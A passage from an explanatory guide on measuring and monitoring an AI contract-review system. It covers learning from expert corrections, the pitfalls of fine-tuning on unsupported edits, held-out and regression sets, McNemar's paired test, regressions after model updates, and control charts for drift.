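The gain of almost 15 points is substantial, but it required asking the "expert" about up to 15% of the clauses. That expert was another language model, which answers instantly and may be more consistent than a group of busy lawyers. ARIA also received clauses that somebody had already extracted, so the test doesn't show whether stored guidance would help a system miss fewer clauses.

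In a second test, He and colleagues used human experts on real cases from TikTok's payment service. The system had to decide whether a customer was the same person as someone on a watchlist. With up to 1,000 questions, it recognised 89.1% of true matches, up from 70.5%, and cleared 80.3% of non-matches, up from 65.4%. Several of the researchers work for ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

The same test offers some evidence that recording reasons helps. With a limit of 100 questions, ARIA recognised 83.3% of the matches when experts could explain their answers and 79.5% when they gave only the correct label. That is a difference of only six cases, since there were just 156 matches. For non-matches, the figures were 74.2% and 71.4%, a difference of more than 300 cases.

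ARIA also dates each piece of advice and marks it as superseded when newer advice replaces it. A contract team needs something similar, or the model may apply last year's payment terms to this year's contracts.

Retraining, also called fine-tuning, changes the model itself so that it reproduces the corrected answers, but it can also teach the model unintended habits. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) looked at 30,000 medical notes that software had drafted and doctors had edited. They estimate that in more than 45% of the notes, the doctor had added something that the software's input didn't support, which the doctor may have known from a conversation or a recent test. A model trained on such notes learns to add plausible details that it has no evidence for.

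The researchers tested this on summaries of hospital stays. Three small open models wrote drafts, and GPT-5.5 simulated a doctor's edits by bringing each draft closer to the summary a real doctor wrote. Training on all the edits made the models' summaries more like the doctors' but less faithful to the patient's records. For one of the models, Qwen 2.5, a score for matching medical terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38, while a score for factual accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale of 1 to 5. When the researchers left the unsupported edits out of the training data, the models' summaries kept much of the gain in similarity and were about as faithful as before training.

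For eight of ten patients, nurse practitioners found the untrained model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on all the edits. A model trained without the unsupported edits did as well or better for nine. The sample was small, the edits were simulated, and the researchers worked with Abridge, a company that sells such software. Still, a contract team could easily make the same mistake of training on corrections that the source text doesn't support. A lawyer who knows about a side letter may correct "not found" to "consent required", although the letter was never in the file. The correction belongs in the table, but training on it would teach the model to report a consent clause in a contract that has none. The log should therefore record whether the AI had the text behind each correction.

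Some edits reflect personal preference rather than an error. One lawyer may shorten every quotation, and another may always add the clause number. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a system that saves each line before and after a support worker edits it. Because some of these edits reflect only preference, a language model checks the edited lines before they become training data, and people check a sample.

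### When lawyers disagree

Two lawyers may give different answers to the same question, and if the log keeps only the later answer, the earlier one looks like an error. The team should keep both answers and the adjudicator's decision. If the adjudicator finds both readings defensible, the question is probably ambiguous, and the team can rewrite it or report such contracts separately. Until then, those answers shouldn't go into the training data or count for or against the AI.

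Wrong reference answers can distort a comparison badly. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked two public datasets that pair sentences with translations into formal logic, and found that about 42% of the reference translations were wrong. The two reviewers, who had similar training, disagreed in 7% to 9% of cases about whether a translation was correct, and settled these by discussion.

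They then retested three models with the corrected data. Measured accuracy rose by 11 to 23 points. On one dataset, Gemma 4's lead over Qwen3 grew from 3.4 points to 15.7. Contract labels are unlikely to be this bad, since reading a notice period is easier than translating a sentence into logic. But a team that compares two versions of its software using poor reference answers could similarly miss a real improvement.

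### Client confidentiality

A correction log holds contract wording, negotiating positions and lawyers' opinions about them, so it may be more sensitive than the contracts themselves. Malik and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared their system with Anthropic's Claude Cowork. They could give the outside product only 40 of the company's 95 playbook entries and four of its five contracts.

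In a law firm, the main danger is that one client's information reaches another. If the firm adds a clause from client A's contract to the prompt as an example, the model could repeat the wording in a review for client B. ABA Formal Opinion 512 says lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering that client's information into a self-learning tool whose output could disclose it. Removing the names may not be enough, because an unusual price formula can identify the deal.

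The firm can keep a separate log for each client and share only general lessons, such as "look up the definition of Assignment". It should also find out whether the software vendor trains its models on users' edits. The team can delete an example from a prompt when a client asks, but it usually can't remove one contract's influence from a model it has retrained. If the firm has to delete a client's contracts when a project ends, it also loses them from its test sets.

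### Testing a change on held-out contracts

A new prompt will nearly always do better on the contracts used to develop it. To test whether it also does better on others, the team needs a held-out set of checked answers that are never used in development. The team should build this set from random, blind checks, because a set built from everyday corrections would contain almost no misses.

Ahmadia and colleagues cite a litigation rule that the person who writes the prompt should not review the control documents or learn anything about their contents. They also warn that a control set may stop being a fair test if the team uses it to decide what to do next. A team that tries 20 prompts and picks the one with the best score on the control set has effectively used that set for development. It should compare the prompts on other contracts and test only the best one on the control set.

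Each contract family has to stay entirely within either the prompt examples or the held-out set. If contracts based on the same template appear in both, a good result may only mean that the model matched wording from the example.

A regression set contains errors the team has already fixed, along with correct answers that a careless fix could spoil. The team runs it after every change to see whether an old problem has come back. For example, it might include three of the supplier's contracts, two contracts with other definitions of "Assignment", and two with an ordinary ban on assignment unrelated to a change of control. Developers can look at this set as often as they like, but they can't use its error rate to estimate the error rate of the whole table. When they have examined some held-out contracts too closely, they can move those contracts to the regression set and replace them in the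 held-out set with newly drawn ones.

### Comparing answers in pairs

The team compares two versions of the system by running both on the same held-out contracts and counting how many answers the change fixed and how many it broke.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 479 | 4 | 483 |
| Old version wrong | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Total | 493 | 7 | 500 |

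The new version fixed 14 answers and broke four. McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, asks whether chance could explain such an imbalance. It ignores the 482 contracts where both versions were right or both were wrong. If the change made no real difference, each of the other 18 would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like the toss of a coin. The chance of four or fewer breaks is

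[C(18,0) + C(18,1) + C(18,2) + C(18,3) + C(18,4)] / 2^18 = 4,048/262,144 = 1.5%

The team doubles this probability to account for an equally large imbalance in the other direction, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. A result this uneven would be unusual if the versions were equally good. With ten fixed and four broken, p would be 0.18, which is weak evidence. With fewer than six changes between right and wrong, the p-value can't be below 0.05, even if all of them are fixes.

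Pairing matters most when the two versions share many errors. If both had been wrong about another 40 contracts, the old version would have 57 errors and the new one 47. A test that treated the results as two separate samples of 500 would give a p-value of about 0.3. McNemar's test would still give 0.03, because the 40 shared errors are not evidence that either version is better.

Before running the test, somebody should reread the 18 contracts, since a mistake in the reference answer can make a fix look like a break. The team should also run the old version twice. Malik and colleagues gave a model the same instructions ten times, with its settings chosen to minimise randomness. With a simple prompt, 76.1% of the answers were right in a single run, but only 69.1% were right in all ten. If the old version's two runs differ on ten of the 500 contracts, many of the 18 changes may not come from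 the new prompt.

A low p-value isn't enough to justify adopting the change. The four new errors may all come from one supplier's template, in which case the team has replaced scattered errors with a systematic one. They may also be more serious than the 14 errors the change fixed, for instance if the new version removed 14 harmless false extractions but missed four suppliers the company can't replace. To protect the held-out set, someone other than the prompt's author should read the four new errors and report only what they have in common.

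Accuracy can stay about the same even when many answers change. For example, a revision that fixes 14 answers and breaks 14 others leaves accuracy unchanged. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) therefore tracks fixes, breaks and the total amount of change across successive versions of a prompt.

The team can also run both versions on all 4,000 contracts. Where the versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only the changed answers affect the difference in accuracy. Each changed answer takes about five minutes to check, because at least one version usually quotes a passage, so checking 150 would take about 13 hours. Checking them all measures the net improvement across the whole table, apart from any mistakes by the checkers, but not the overall error rate. If both versions misread the supplier's 80 contracts in the same way, those errors won't be among the 150 changed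 answers.

### What a software update can break

A newer model may be better on average and still get some answers wrong that the old one got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these negative flips and finds no signal that predicts them in every case. A team therefore can't rely on any one signal, such as low confidence scores, to find the answers an update has broken.

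*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured such losses when models judged search results. With a simple prompt, switching from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 made 6.7% of the previously correct judgments wrong. The losses were larger in nearly all the model families tested when the prompt led the model through a detailed rubric, perhaps because a small change in one step can alter the final result. These models are old now, but the finding should concern a team that has spent months refining a long prompt for one model.

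Changing the search component, which selects the passages the model receives, can also introduce errors. *RAGFlip* (2026) tested replacements for this component in a system that answers general questions. The old search had found a relevant passage for 6,484 questions, but one of the replacements found none for 143 of them. The system had answered 24 of those 143 correctly before the switch and got all 24 wrong afterwards. Those 24 are 0.4% of the 6,484 questions, so an average score would barely move. In a contract table, however, those answers might all depend on the same kind of schedule.

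### Monitoring over time

Performance can drift even if users change nothing themselves, as vendors update their products and new contracts arrive. Factories have used control charts to detect such changes since the 1920s. A control chart plots the error rate of each period's sample against the usual rate, with limits that the error rate would rarely cross by chance alone.

Suppose the elusion rate is normally 3% and the team checks 200 random "not found" answers every quarter. The limits are usually three standard errors from the normal rate:

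3% ± 3 × √(0.03 × 0.97/200) = 3% ± 3.6%

The upper limit is 6.6%, or just over 13 misses, so the team investigates if it finds 14 or more. If the underlying miss rate hasn't changed, this rule causes a false alarm in about 0.3% of quarters. The lower limit is below zero, so the team can ignore it.

The chart detects large changes quickly. If a tenth of the new "not found" answers came from a template that the AI always misreads, the elusion rate would rise to almost 13%, and the chart would signal the change about 99% of the time. But if the rate doubled to 6%, the chart would have only a 32% chance of signaling it each quarter, so the team would wait three quarters on average for an alarm. Each round of checks would take 150 hours.

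A cumulative-sum chart usually reveals a small, lasting increase in the error rate sooner, because it carries evidence over from one period to the next. The team can score each answer as in Wald's sequential test, but with the normal error rate of 3% and the doubled rate of 6%. A correct answer then subtracts 0.031 and a wrong one adds 0.69, so the score tends to fall at the normal rate and rise at the doubled one. The score never falls below zero, because a long run of correct answers could otherwise offset later errors and hide a decline. The team investigates when the score passes a limit set in advance.

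Some charts need no human checks. If the AI normally reports a consent clause in 20% of contracts, a quarter with 1,000 similar new contracts should produce about 200 reports, with limits of 162 and 238. A count of 150 would be a clear warning, although it wouldn't show whether the AI had got worse or the contracts were different. The team can make the same comparison within each family. If the AI used to find the clause in every contract based on a template and now finds it in none, somebody should read one of those contracts the same day.

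The system can also use a second model's grades to monitor performance between human checks. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), a model that graded extracted values agreed with the reference answers 80.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the model that had extracted them. But a grader that is wrong about a fifth of the time can't measure an error rate of 3%, so a sudden rise in the number of answers it disputes is mainly a reason to check the output.

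The number of everyday corrections is a poor substitute for any of these charts. It may fall because the AI has improved, or because people have started to trust the table and stopped opening the contracts.

Known changes call for a test straight away, without waiting for the next point on a chart.

| What changed | What to test |
|---|---|
| Model, prompt or settings | Regression set, held-out set in pairs, then the changed answers in the current table |
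| Search component or character recognition | The same, with extra scans, long files and schedules |
| New template, drafter or language | At least three contracts from each new family, then a random sample of the batch |
| Playbook | Old reference answers for risk ratings, then the ratings themselves |

A change in the mix of contracts can change the overall error rate even if the AI performs as before on each type. Suppose the AI gets 2% of answers wrong in English contracts and 8% in German ones. If a tenth of the contracts are German, the overall rate is 2.6%. After the company buys a German competitor and their share rises to 40%, the rate is 4.4%. Going back to an older prompt wouldn't help. The team needs to add German contracts to its held-out set, and it may want to write a separate version of the question for them.
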